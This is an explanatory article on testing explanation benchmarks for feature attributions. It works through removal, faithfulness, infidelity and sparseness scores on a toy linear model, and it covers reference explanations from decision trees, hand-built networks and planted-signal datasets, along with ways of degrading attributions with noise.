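# Whether explanation benchmarks respond to degraded attributions

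## What explanation benchmarks measure and why they need testing

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a table column) a number for its contribution to that output. When a model classifies a photograph as a dog, for instance, an attribution assigns a value to every pixel, and people usually view the values as a heatmap over the photograph. Researchers have published dozens of methods for computing these numbers, including SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, and the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features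 in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

An explanation benchmark uses data and a scoring rule to rate the quality of explanations or of the methods that produce them. It usually measures faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, rather than how convincing it looks to people. A convincing explanation can be unfaithful. For example, a heatmap that neatly outlines the dog in a photo will satisfy most viewers even if the model relied on the grass.

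Benchmarks can be wrong too, so researchers test them. In a degradation test, they progressively damage explanations and check whether the benchmark's scores fall accordingly. This is a kind of meta-evaluation, the evaluation of an evaluation method. A very small model is enough to show what the scores compute and why they therefore need testing.

### A model with a known explanation

Take a model with six inputs that computes

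f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

and makes no use of x₅ and x₆. Let all six inputs equal 1, so that the output is 10, and let "removing" a feature mean setting it to 0. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 4 whatever else is already gone, removing x₂ lowers it by 3, and so on. The exact attribution is (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0), and its entries add up to the output.

Almost no model of practical interest is this easy to explain. Suppose a model computes x₁ · x₂ and both inputs are 1. Setting either input to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, so a method that removes features one at a time gives each a contribution of 1, for a total of 2, even though the output is only 1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added, gives each input ½, and both answers are correctly calculated.

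The exact attribution also depends on what "removing" a feature means. In the linear model, (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) is exact if removal means setting a feature to 0. If removal means setting it to 1, which would be natural if 1 were its average value in the data, removing any feature leaves the output unchanged and the exact attribution is six zeros. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between methods to choices of this kind, and they conclude that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed until someone makes these choices. For most neural networks, nobody has an exact attribution even relative to a chosen baseline.

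### Removal scores

The oldest family of scores rests on a simple thought. If an explanation ranks the features correctly, then deleting the ones at the top should wreck the output quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), worked this out for images, where they overwrote small regions one after another. Write x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input without its k highest-ranked features and L for the number of steps. In the version that Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, use, the deletion score is the average output along the way:

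Deletion = (1/L) · Σ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), for k = 1, …, L

This method removes the most relevant features first (MoRF), and a low value counts as good. In the six-feature model, removing features in the order given by the exact attribution leaves outputs of 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.67. With a random order, the expected output after k removals is 10 · (1 − k/6), which averages 4.17 over the six steps. The worst order starts with x₆ and x₅ and ends with x₁, leaving outputs of 10, 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0, with a mean of 6.67.

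Removal with the least relevant features first, LeRF, reverses the expectation: the output should hold up for as long as possible, and a high average is good. Samek and colleagues combined the two by averaging the gap between the curves, this time counting from the untouched input at k = 0:

ABPC = (1/(L+1)) · Σ [f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ under LeRF) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ under MoRF)], for k = 0, …, L

The exact attribution scores 30/7, or 4.29, a random ranking scores 0 on average, and the reversed ranking scores −4.29. Another variant, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) instead of the output, which gives 7.14 for the exact attribution. The convention matters when comparing scores across papers, because the same explanation of the same model can score 1.67, 4.29 or 7.14 depending on which one is used.

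Insertion starts from a blank input and puts features back, most relevant first. In this example, the outputs are 4, 7, 9, 10, 10 and 10, and their mean is 8.33. Gevaert and colleagues treat insertion as equal to LeRF deletion when every feature is used. Both pass through the same partial inputs, but their averages differ (8.33 for insertion and 6.67 for deletion here) because insertion ends on the full input and deletion ends on the empty one.

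Doubling every attribution, to (8, 6, 4, 2, 0, 0), doesn't change the order of removal, so every score in this family stays the same. The scores are also the same for (1000, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0), which badly misrepresents what the model computes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a formal definition of the area over the perturbation curve that also uses the heatmap only to rank regions. Removal scores can measure whether an explanation puts the features in the right order, but not whether the attributions are the right size.

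A deletion score depends on what replaces the removed features as well as on the explanation. For pixels, Gevaert and colleagues consider the dataset's average value, random values and a blur of the neighbouring pixels. Any of these can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data, and the model's output may be unreliable on such an input. To limit this effect, they remove at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion score. Scores of this kind are still in use. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), a study of transformer models for EEG recordings, uses an adapted MoRF score to validate its heatmaps and gives the results relative to random.

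### Scores that use the sizes

Faithfulness correlation brings the sizes in. The evaluator picks many random subsets S of the features and notes two numbers for each: the sum of the attributions in S, and the drop in the output when the features in S are removed together. The score is the correlation between the two across subsets:

FC = corr( Σ eᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x without S) )

where eᵢ is the attribution of feature i. Sensitivity-n is the same idea with every subset of size n. For the exact attribution the sum equals the drop every time, so the correlation is 1. The absurd (1000, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0), which passed the removal test with full marks, falls to 0.70 if the evaluator uses all subsets of one fixed size. Doubling, however, still goes unnoticed, because a correlation does not change when one of its two variables is multiplied by a positive constant.

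Infidelity measures the error directly. Let I be a random change to the input. An attribution implies that subtracting I should lower the output by I · e (each change times its attribution, summed), and infidelity is the average squared gap between this and what happens:

Infidelity = E[ (β · (I · e) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Lower infidelity is better. Gevaert and colleagues include a scaling factor, β, to make different methods comparable. It equals E[(I · e)(f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[(I · e)²], the multiplier that minimizes the error. Suppose I removes one of the six features, chosen at random. The exact attribution has infidelity 0. Without β, the doubled attribution has infidelity 5, the average of the squared errors 16, 9, 4, 1, 0 and 0. With β, which is ½ in this case, its infidelity is 0 again. Whether infidelity responds to doubling therefore depends on whether β is included, which readers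 of the results table may not be told.

### Scores that leave the model out

People find an explanation easier to take in when it singles out a few features, and some scores reward just that. Sparseness is the Gini index of the absolute attributions, sorted from smallest to largest:

Sparseness = Σ (2i − d − 1) · eᵢ / (d · Σ eᵢ), for i = 1, …, d

where d is the number of features. Complexity is the entropy of the shares pᵢ = |eᵢ| / Σ|eⱼ|:

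Complexity = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

High sparseness and low complexity count as good. The exact attribution has a sparseness of 0.5 and a complexity of 1.28 (the maximum entropy for six features is 1.79). Neither formula uses f or depends on which feature has which value, so rearranging the six values changes neither score. The values 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 can be arranged over six features in 360 distinct ways, and all of them have the same two scores, though only one is correct.

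Stability scores concern the method more than the single explanation. Max-sensitivity recomputes the attribution for many inputs y within a small distance r of x and records the largest change:

Max-sensitivity = max ‖E(x) − E(y)‖, over all y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ r

where E(x) is the attribution that the method gives for input x. If each input of the six-feature model may move by 0.1 in either direction, the exact attribution of x₁ moves by up to 0.4, and that is the score when one measures change by its largest entry and does not normalise. A method that returned (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4) for every input would have a max-sensitivity of 0, which is perfect.

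Overlap scores compare an attribution with a region that someone has marked in advance, such as the outline of the object in a photograph. The pointing game gives 1 if the largest attribution falls inside the region and 0 otherwise. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution inside the region. A third score takes as many top-ranked features as the region contains and divides the size of their intersection with the region by the size of their union with it. With x₁ and x₂ marked, the exact attribution scores 1, 0.7 and 1, and swapping the 4 and the 3 would leave all three scores unchanged. A larger problem is that the outline shows where the object is, and the model may have found its evidence elsewhere. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, found that overlap scores on ImageNet photographs reacted weakly even when they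 disrupted the input enough to change the prediction. They suspect that a large marked region lets almost any explanation score well. Their boxes around handwritten digits covered about 35% of the image, and in some cases up to 64%.

The table compares three explanations of the six-feature model. The reversed explanation gives both x₁ and x₂ a value of zero, and x₂ is removed first when the removal score is computed.

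| Score | Exact (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | Doubled (8, 6, 4, 2, 0, 0) | Reversed (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF deletion (low is good) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| Faithfulness correlation, all subsets of one size (high is good) | 1 | 1 | −0.95 |
| Infidelity without β (low is good) | 0 | 5 | 8.67 |
| Infidelity with β (low is good) | 0 | 0 | 4.91 |
| Sparseness (high is good) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
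| Complexity (low is good) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Relevance mass accuracy, x₁ and x₂ marked (high is good) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

### What follows when a score does not respond

Some of the ties in this table are harmless. If a score doesn't change when all the attributions are doubled, that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which features mattered most. The ties for sparseness and complexity are more serious, because these metrics give the correct explanation and its exact reverse the same value.

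Suppose a person has either the exact or the reversed attribution, thinks the two equally likely, and then learns that its sparseness is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is the exact one are multiplied by the probability of seeing 0.5 if it is exact, divided by the probability of seeing 0.5 if it is reversed. That ratio is 1, so the odds don't change, and the score gives no information about which attribution is faithful. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested whether their own new score responds to degraded attributions before they used it, reasoning that a score that stays the same when its input is destroyed cannot rank explanations.

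Attribution methods differ in how concentrated their outputs are, so a sparseness score will rank them, perhaps very stably and with small error bars. This ranking reflects concentration, and a reader who takes it as a ranking of quality will be misled even if the score was computed correctly.

Selbæk and Hammer describe a subtler instance, a way of scoring SHAP explanations that they warn against. It predicts the model's output at a new point by averaging the summed SHAP values of nearby points, with closer points weighted more heavily, and adding back the average prediction. The accuracy of this prediction is meant to show how much information the explanations contain about the model, but it measures how well the model's output can be guessed from its outputs nearby. This is because the SHAP values for a given prediction always sum to that prediction minus the average one, however the method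 spreads the credit over the features. If every attribution were replaced by a fabricated one with the same sum, as (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4) has the same sum as (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0), the score would not change. It could still be high on one dataset and low on another, and the difference could be mistaken for a finding about SHAP.

Sparseness and complexity were not designed to measure faithfulness, as Selbæk and Hammer say. Brevity is worth measuring, even though a brief explanation can be wrong. But a benchmark suite that reports concentration next to faithfulness can lead users to read a better score as a better explanation. That reading can be more wrong than the six-feature model suggests, because some metrics give damaged explanations better scores than intact ones.

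### Why nobody can simply check against the truth

The direct way to validate a benchmark would be to test whether it distinguishes explanations known to be right from those known to be wrong. Researchers can check a classifier by counting its errors on labelled test data, but explanations of neural networks have no labels. Hedström and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the challenge of unverifiability. They describe evaluation as a chain from the data and the model to the explanation, and from there to the score. Researchers can check the first part of the chain against labels, but not the explanation, and therefore not the score computed from it. Hedström and colleagues argue that nobody can establish the validity of a score (whether it measures what it should), although one can still study its reliability (whether it behaves consistently).

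Datasets with planted evidence partly address the lack of true labels for explanations. If a researcher pastes an object into a background and trains a model to recognise the object, the researcher knows which pixels should matter. Hedström and colleagues object that this label still describes the data, and the model may have used other evidence to reach its answer. A true label would require perfect knowledge of the model, which we have in the linear example but not for a network.

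Comparing benchmarks with one another does not help much. Gevaert and colleagues ran 14 attribution methods on 8 image datasets and found mostly low correlations between different scores. This suggests that the scores measure different things, but it does not show which of them measures faithfulness. In an example from Hedström and colleagues, the same method ranked first of three on one faithfulness score and last on another. Agreement between scores would not show that they measure faithfulness either. Sparseness and complexity, for example, agree perfectly on all 360 arrangements of the six numbers.

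Hedström and colleagues work around the missing labels by changing the input or the model's weights and checking whether the predicted class changes. When a slight change leaves the class the same, they expect the scores to remain stable, and when a drastic change flips the class, they expect the scores to change. They also tried the procedure on a dummy that returned the same scores for every input, and it received the maximum mark for stability and zero for reactivity. Both tests are therefore needed, and their results are best read separately, because the paper's summary measure averages them and so gives the dummy 0.5, slightly above the 0.48 for faithfulness correlation on ImageNet.

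This approach has a gap, which its authors acknowledge. After a drastic change to the input or the model, nobody knows how the explanation should have changed, because it can't be verified either before or after the change. An unchanged score could therefore be either unresponsive or correct.

We can test a benchmark without knowing the correct explanation by degrading the explanations it scores. The model and the input stay the same, so the correct explanation does too. Selbæk and Hammer add noise to explanations rather than data for this reason, since noisy data would change the correct explanation. Nobody can say whether a particular SHAP heatmap deserves a score of 0.9 or 0.6. But if we shuffle its values over the image, or blend in a growing share λ of noise, as in (1 − λ) × reference + λ × noise, we can say with some confidence that the result is worse than the original, and that it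 gets worse as λ grows. A score meant to rank explanations should at least reproduce that order.

Shuffling an attribution can be expected to make it worse only on average, over many shuffles and many inputs. Of the 720 ways to shuffle the six values of the exact attribution, two leave it unchanged, because two of the values are zeros, and others do only slight harm. The expectation also assumes that the original was better than a random ordering. Shuffling the reversed attribution (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4) will improve it more often than not.

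## Choosing a starting explanation whose quality is known

A degradation test starts from an intact reference explanation, which has to be better than noise for the test to work. To get this reference, researchers can read it from a transparent model, build a network by hand so that they know what it computes, plant a signal in the data that an accurate model has to use, or take the output of an attribution method they trust.

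### Decision trees

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether a given pixel is brighter than some threshold. The tests on the path from the root of the tree to a leaf determine the prediction, so anyone can list the features the tree used. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used this property in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* to test four faithfulness scores on explanations they regarded as exact.

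They trained decision trees on images of 128 by 128 pixels, with each pixel as a feature. Their explanation of a prediction weights the pixels on its path through the tree by impurity and gives all others zero. Impurity measures how mixed the training examples are, and the training algorithm uses it to choose the tree's questions. The resulting explanation is a handful of scattered pixels.

The study used two synthetic datasets of 52,000 images each, 2,000 of which served for scoring. The images contain circles, squares and crosses, and the tree has to predict a number that depends on how many there are of each:

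y = ½ · sin(π/2 · circles) + ¼ · sin(π/2 · squares) + ⅙ · sin(π/2 · crosses)

Images in AIXI-Shape have black backgrounds, while those in TXUXIv3 have photographed textures. Blacking out part of a black background produces a fairly ordinary image, whereas a black patch on a texture is more likely to be out of distribution. The trees were inaccurate (mean absolute error of about 0.26 on labels between −0.92 and 0.92), but that doesn't matter here because an explanation can be faithful to a bad model.

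| Score | Perfect value, according to the study | Mean on AIXI-Shape | Mean on TXUXIv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86.3 million |

Faithfulness estimate is similar to faithfulness correlation but removes one region at a time, and region perturbation is the MoRF score of Samek and colleagues. Results varied widely between images. Infidelity ranged from 0 to 481 on the black backgrounds and from 3 to 48 billion on the textured ones.

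Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that an exact explanation is at distance zero from the truth, so any nonzero distance in a score must be the score's error. By this argument, all four scores fail before anyone adds noise. A user who trusts such a score may reject a correct explanation, and a score that starts near the bottom of its range has little room to fall as the explanation is degraded.

This argument is not quite right, however, because the list of pixels is exact but the weights are not exact in the sense that the scores require. Impurity describes how well a question sorted the training data, while the scores compare attributions with changes in the output. For some models, no attribution could get a perfect score. One is the earlier model x₁ · x₂, which a tree can compute with two questions if the inputs are 0 or 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either or both lowers the output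 by 1. An infidelity of 0 would therefore need two attributions of 1 that add up to 1, which is impossible. The best attributions are ⅔ each, which leave an average squared error of 1/9 over the three removals. Region perturbation doesn't have a natural maximum of 1 either. If a tree correctly predicts ½ for an image with a single circle, an average drop of 1 would require the output to average −½ during removal.

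The comparison between the two datasets is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what counts as perfect. Faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30 when the background changed, although the same rule produced both sets of explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the drop to out-of-distribution inputs. They write that all four scores got significantly worse on the textures, but region perturbation hardly changed. They scored only intact explanations, so a score that starts at 0.30 might still rank damaged versions in the right order.

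### Networks built by hand

Few people want an explanation of a decision tree on pixels. To get closer to the models that they do want to explain, a researcher can keep the architecture of a neural network and set the weights by hand. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built networks of this kind. Their main one takes an image with differently coloured patches on a plain background and reports which colour covers the most pixels. Its building block is the ReLU, a unit that returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two steps are enough to detect a whole number N:

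Gᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

D_N(x) = ReLU(G_(N−1)(x) − G_N(x))

For whole numbers, Gᵢ is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so D_N is 1 only if x equals N. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as ResNet-8, a small conventional image classifier.

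Before the last step, the network's output for orange is the number of orange pixels, so the exact attribution gives 1 to every orange pixel and 0 to everything else. The last step, a softmax, turns the counts into probabilities that sum to 1, so pixels of other colours lower the probability of orange. Their attributions are therefore negative, but they differ in size because a pixel of a common rival colour lowers that probability more than a pixel of a rare one. Zhang and colleagues compare attributions with masks that give every relevant pixel the same weight, so their reference is more reliable for the sign and location of attributions than for their size. They can also add channels that react erratically to colours absent from the dataset. These channels imitate how a trained network behaves on out-of-distribution inputs without changing the correct explanation of ordinary images.

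*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. It pairs small datasets with networks that each do one thing. One network computes a weighted sum, another has a yes-or-no feature that switches the weight of a second feature between two values, and others compute a logical AND or OR. For these networks, the package supplies an exact reference value for every feature, derived by setting inputs to a baseline, usually 0. The reference is incomplete for a classifier in which some features add the same constant to every class and so cannot affect the prediction. It assigns these features zero but doesn't divide the credit among the rest. The package supplies no reference for a network with abrupt changes of gradient or for arbitrary logical formulas.

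The rule for sharing credit also matters. When the switch in the second network is on, a Shapley value gives the switch part of the credit for the changed weight. This is probably why a method that estimates Shapley values had a mean squared error of 0.073 on this network, while Integrated Gradients had an error of 0. Anyone who starts from these references should check that the benchmark uses the same baseline and rule for sharing credit.

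Hand-built networks can also behave differently from trained ones. In one pair of networks, one hand-built and the other trained for the same task, some features cancel the effect of others. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the cancellation pushes gradients inside the hand-built network to zero, whereas training spreads the behaviour over many neurons. A benchmark that responds properly on a hand-built network that counts colours could therefore fail on a trained one.

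### Planting a signal in real data

A researcher who wants to work with trained networks can alter the data instead, so that only one part of the input can account for high accuracy. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, call such datasets semi-natural. One of theirs uses photographs of similar bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and they prepare it as follows when the planted signal is a watermark:

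1. They collect 1,200 photographs of each species and set aside 100 of each for testing.
2. They reassign the labels. Each photograph keeps its label with probability r = 0.5 and otherwise gets the label of the other species, so nothing in the original photograph predicts the new label.
3. They add the watermark to every photograph whose new label is positive and leave the others alone.
4. They train a network on the result and measure its accuracy on the test photographs.

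A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most p* = max(r, 1 − r), which is 0.5 here. It could do better by luck, but the probability that it gets at least m of N test photographs right is no more than

Σ C(N, n) · p*ⁿ · (1 − p*)^(N − n), for n = m, …, N

A network that ignored the watermark would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% accuracy on 200 test photographs, and about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of reaching 95%. A network that reaches 95% is therefore using the watermark, and it relies on almost nothing else because nothing else helps it predict the label. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with various species and alterations, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy.

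For these networks, the correct attribution lies almost entirely inside the area where the watermark can appear, even in photographs without a watermark, because its absence is the evidence for the negative label. If each class had its own watermark in its own place, the correct area would include both places.

The relevance mass accuracy for this area, computed from absolute values, should be close to 1. If the watermark covers 5% of the photograph, a random attribution scores about 0.05. A map with 1 inside the area and 0 outside is therefore a good reference, except that nobody knows how the network divides its reliance among the watermark's pixels. Moving credit out of the area certainly damages the explanation, but moving it around inside the area may not, because the network may need only one letter.

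If r is above 0.5, the birds still carry some information about the label, and the altered area's correct share of the credit is no longer fixed. Zhou and colleagues derive a lower limit for that share from the Shapley value, applied to accuracy over the dataset rather than to a single output. For a network with accuracy p, the altered area should get at least (2p − r − 0.5)/(2p − 1) of the credit. With perfect accuracy this is 1.5 − r, so the area should get at least 80% at r = 0.7 and at least half when the original labels are unchanged (r = 1).

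The method works for text too. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model that gets over 97% of the labels right must be using the articles.

### How the planted region can differ from what the model used

Without the reassignment of labels, high accuracy is much weaker evidence that a network uses the region marked as correct. The image datasets in *XAI-Units* place shapes on textured backgrounds and mark the shape as the correct region. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, DeepLIFT (a method that passes credit backwards through a network) put 94% of its attribution on the shape for a convolutional network. When some shapes appeared mostly on certain backgrounds, it put only 52% there, even though test accuracy rose from 86% to 93%.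 Lee and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to use the background. A reference that marked only the shape would have described the more accurate network badly.

A network can also ignore part of what the researcher planted. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, each with a large shape in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. It classified both images correctly, and still did so when only the edge shapes were present. With only the central shapes, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Training on two images is an extreme case, but a network can ignore part of any signal that has redundant parts.

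Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, acknowledge that a network may not need every pixel of the shapes they planted. They put tetrominoes, figures made of four square blocks, into noisy 64-by-64-pixel images and trained networks to tell a T from an L, or to solve harder variants of the task. They accepted a network once its test accuracy reached 80%. Where the T and the L have fixed positions, the correct region includes both, because the absence of a shape from its position is also informative. One of their measures, a version of relevance mass accuracy, does not penalise an explanation for leaving out pixels in the correct region.

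In some versions of Clark and colleagues' images, neighbouring pixels share the same noise. Suppose pixel a contains a signal of 1 plus noise of 0.6, and its neighbour b, outside the shape, contains only the noise. A network that computes a − b recovers the signal exactly, so b improves the prediction without carrying any information about the label. Statisticians call b a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues count it as unimportant, because they require an important feature to be associated with the label. But setting b to 0 changes the output from 1 to 1.6, so a faithful explanation of the network has to include b. With such backgrounds, the planted region correctly shows where the evidence about the label lies but omits pixels the network used, so a low faithfulness score for that region could be correct.

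Yang and Kim (2019) make a more modest claim in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. Their dataset, BAM, consists of 100,000 images in which they pasted one of ten kinds of object into one of ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object pixels therefore matter more to the object network than to the scene network, and this comparison doesn't require knowing how much credit they deserve in either.

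Yang and Kim also tried to make a finer scale by pasting a dog into all the images of one scene class, then two, and so on up to ten. The more classes contain the dog, the less it helps identify the scene. They tested this on images of bamboo forests, which always had the dog in training. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes contained it, and by almost nothing when seven or more did, so the scale has only two clear levels of importance.

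### Taking a trusted method's output as good enough

Often nobody can rebuild or retrain the model, so the remaining option is to run a respected attribution method on it and damage the output. F-Fidelity, which introduces a removal benchmark, does this with Integrated Gradients, GradCAM and SmoothGrad Squared. We then know how the attributions rank in quality but not how good each one is, and we know the ranking only if the original method beats noise on that model.

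Some attribution methods barely outperform uniform or random attributions. In the altered beer reviews, articles made up 7.9% of the words, and Zhou and colleagues found that the model's attention weights, which many people have read as attributions, gave them 8.6%. If someone used these weights as a reference and gradually blended in uniform weights, the share on the articles would fall from 8.6% to 7.9%, while a correct reference would start near 100%. Failure to detect a decline of 0.7 points would be little evidence against a benchmark. In the experiments of Clark and colleagues, many popular methods also did no better in some settings than random maps or edge detectors that ignore the model.

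A good method can fail because of one setting or a fault in the software. Integrated Gradients measures contributions relative to a baseline image, usually black. On the colour-counting network, it failed Zhang and colleagues' test with a black baseline but passed with the true background, a nearly black grey. Lee and colleagues traced a large error in DeepLIFT to the way Captum, a popular library, applied a normalisation step. The error disappeared when they corrected the step.

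Before relying on an attribution method, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing it on a model trained so that it must use a known feature, to see whether the method finds that feature. In their tests, SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered area when that area covered 40% of the image. This is well above chance, but results depended strongly on the type of alteration, so success with watermarks is weak evidence that a method will detect blurring or a shift in hue.

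Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contains a trigger word. In the version that responded most reliably, attribution by removing words one at a time put all the attribution on the trigger, while Integrated Gradients put 4% there. In a less reliable version, removing words put only 8% on it. The dry run needs a model that has really learned the planted behaviour, or its result is weak evidence about the method. *ChaosMining* (2024), a benchmark with planted features in numerical, image and audio data, similarly reports that attribution methods found the planted features better when the model had learned the task better.

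### Which reference to use

Knowing which explanations are better than others is enough to test whether a score falls as damage increases. Interpreting the score itself, for instance calling 0.8 good, requires a reference explanation whose absolute quality is known. For tables, this reference can be an exact attribution for each feature. For images, text and audio, it is usually a region that should receive all the credit. For example, the audio recordings in ChaosMining have ten channels, and only one contains the spoken command that the model must recognise.

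| Data | When absolute quality matters | When an order is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | A hand-built network from Lee and colleagues with exact attributions; a decision tree if only the features used matter | A method that has passed the unit tests |
| Images | The colour-counting network of Zhang and colleagues, or altered photographs in the manner of Zhou and colleagues if the network must be a trained one | The paired networks of Yang and Kim, or a method that has passed a dry run |
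| Text | Reviews with altered articles, or a model that responds reliably to a trigger word | A method that finds the planted words |
| Audio | Recordings with the signal in one channel, as in *ChaosMining* | A method that finds that channel |

With BAM, the same map of the object explains one network better than the other, so the test has to compare a benchmark's scores for that map on both networks. A trusted method fits a degradation series more directly, because its intact explanation of a single network is better than the damaged one.

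## Making graded, worse versions of an explanation

Once testers have a reference explanation, they make progressively worse versions of it. The reference and these versions form a degradation series, which runs from the intact reference to an explanation that carries no information about the model. Testers usually degrade the reference by adding random noise. Besides making an explanation less accurate, noise can make it larger, rougher or less concentrated, and a score may respond to one of those changes instead of the loss of accuracy.

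### Mixing the reference with noise

The simplest recipe is a weighted average:

damaged = (1 − λ) × reference + λ × noise

The mixing weight λ ranges from 0, which leaves the reference unchanged, to 1, which leaves only noise. The noise has one value per feature, which a tester can draw at random or get by shuffling the reference's own values. Shuffling guarantees that the noise has the same mean and spread as the reference.

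This example uses the six-feature model again, with its exact attribution (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) and a shuffled copy, (0, 0, 4, 3, 2, 1), as the noise. The table gives the mean output under MoRF removal (lower is better), averaged over the possible orders where features tie.

| λ | Damaged explanation | Correlation with reference | Mean MoRF output | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
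| 0.25 | (3, 2.25, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.94 | 1.83 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5, 3, 2, 1, 0.5) | 0.54 | 2.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | (1, 0.75, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.75) | −0.10 | 4.42 | 0.33 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 4, 3, 2, 1) | −0.43 | 5.42 | 0.50 |

The MoRF output gets worse at every step, as it should, but unevenly. It rises by 0.17 in the first quarter of the series and by 1.67 in the third, because only changes of order affect the score. At λ = 0.05 the mixture is (3.8, 2.85, 2.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.05), which has the same order as the reference, so the score stays the same. The order first changes at λ = 0.2, between x₂ and x₃. A tester who tried only 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 would see a flat score and might wrongly blame the benchmark. In a heatmap with thousands of pixels, some pixels will change rank at almost any λ, but the first to do so will mostly have nearly equal values.

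Sparseness falls to 0.27 and then returns to its starting value. A mixture is less concentrated than either of its components because the high values of one fall where the other has low values. Anyone who stopped at λ = 0.5 would wrongly conclude that sparseness detects damage.

The last two mixtures do worse than a random order, which averages 4.17, because this shuffle happens to give zeros to the two most important features. Over all shuffles of six values, the correlation with the reference averages 0 but has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a tester with small tables should average over many shuffles. For a heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.004, so the choice of shuffle makes little difference.

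### Equal steps in λ are not equal steps in quality

Suppose the noise is independent of the reference and has the same variance, V. The covariance between the mixture and the reference is then (1 − λ)V, because the noise contributes nothing to it, and the variance of the mixture is ((1 − λ)² + λ²)V. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = (1 − λ) / √((1 − λ)² + λ²)

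The correlation is 0.97 at λ = 0.2, 0.71 at λ = 0.5 and 0.24 at λ = 0.8. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 lowers the correlation by 0.03, while raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers it by 0.28. If a score hardly changes at λ = 0.2, that may be because the explanation is hardly damaged.

A tester who wants equal steps in correlation can solve the formula for λ. Correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 require λ = 0.47, 0.63 and 0.79. Correlation is only one measure of quality, but these steps mean the same thing for every reference.

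The formula also depends on the noise having the right size. If its standard deviation is k times that of the reference, the correlation becomes

(1 − λ) / √((1 − λ)² + k²λ²)

Attributions of single pixels are often tiny. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.01 and the tester draws noise with a standard deviation of 1, the default in most software. Then k is 100, and the correlation falls to 0.04 by λ = 0.2. Every explanation in the series except the first is practically pure noise, so even a crude benchmark will distinguish the first from the rest. With k = 0.1, the correlation is still 0.93 at λ = 0.8, so a good benchmark may look insensitive.

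Even with matched noise, mixing reduces the standard deviation to √((1 − λ)² + λ²) times the original, or 71% of it at λ = 0.5. A score that uses the sizes of attributions could respond to this shrinkage. Rescaling each mixture to the mean and standard deviation of the reference removes the problem.

### Replacing, adding and shuffling

A tester can replace a proportion p of the values with noise and leave the others alone, instead of mixing noise into every value. If the noise has the same mean and variance as the reference, the expected correlation with the reference is 1 − p, so equal steps in p lower it by equal amounts. "20% noise" can mean a correlation of 0.8 if the noise replaces values, or 0.97 if it is mixed into them.

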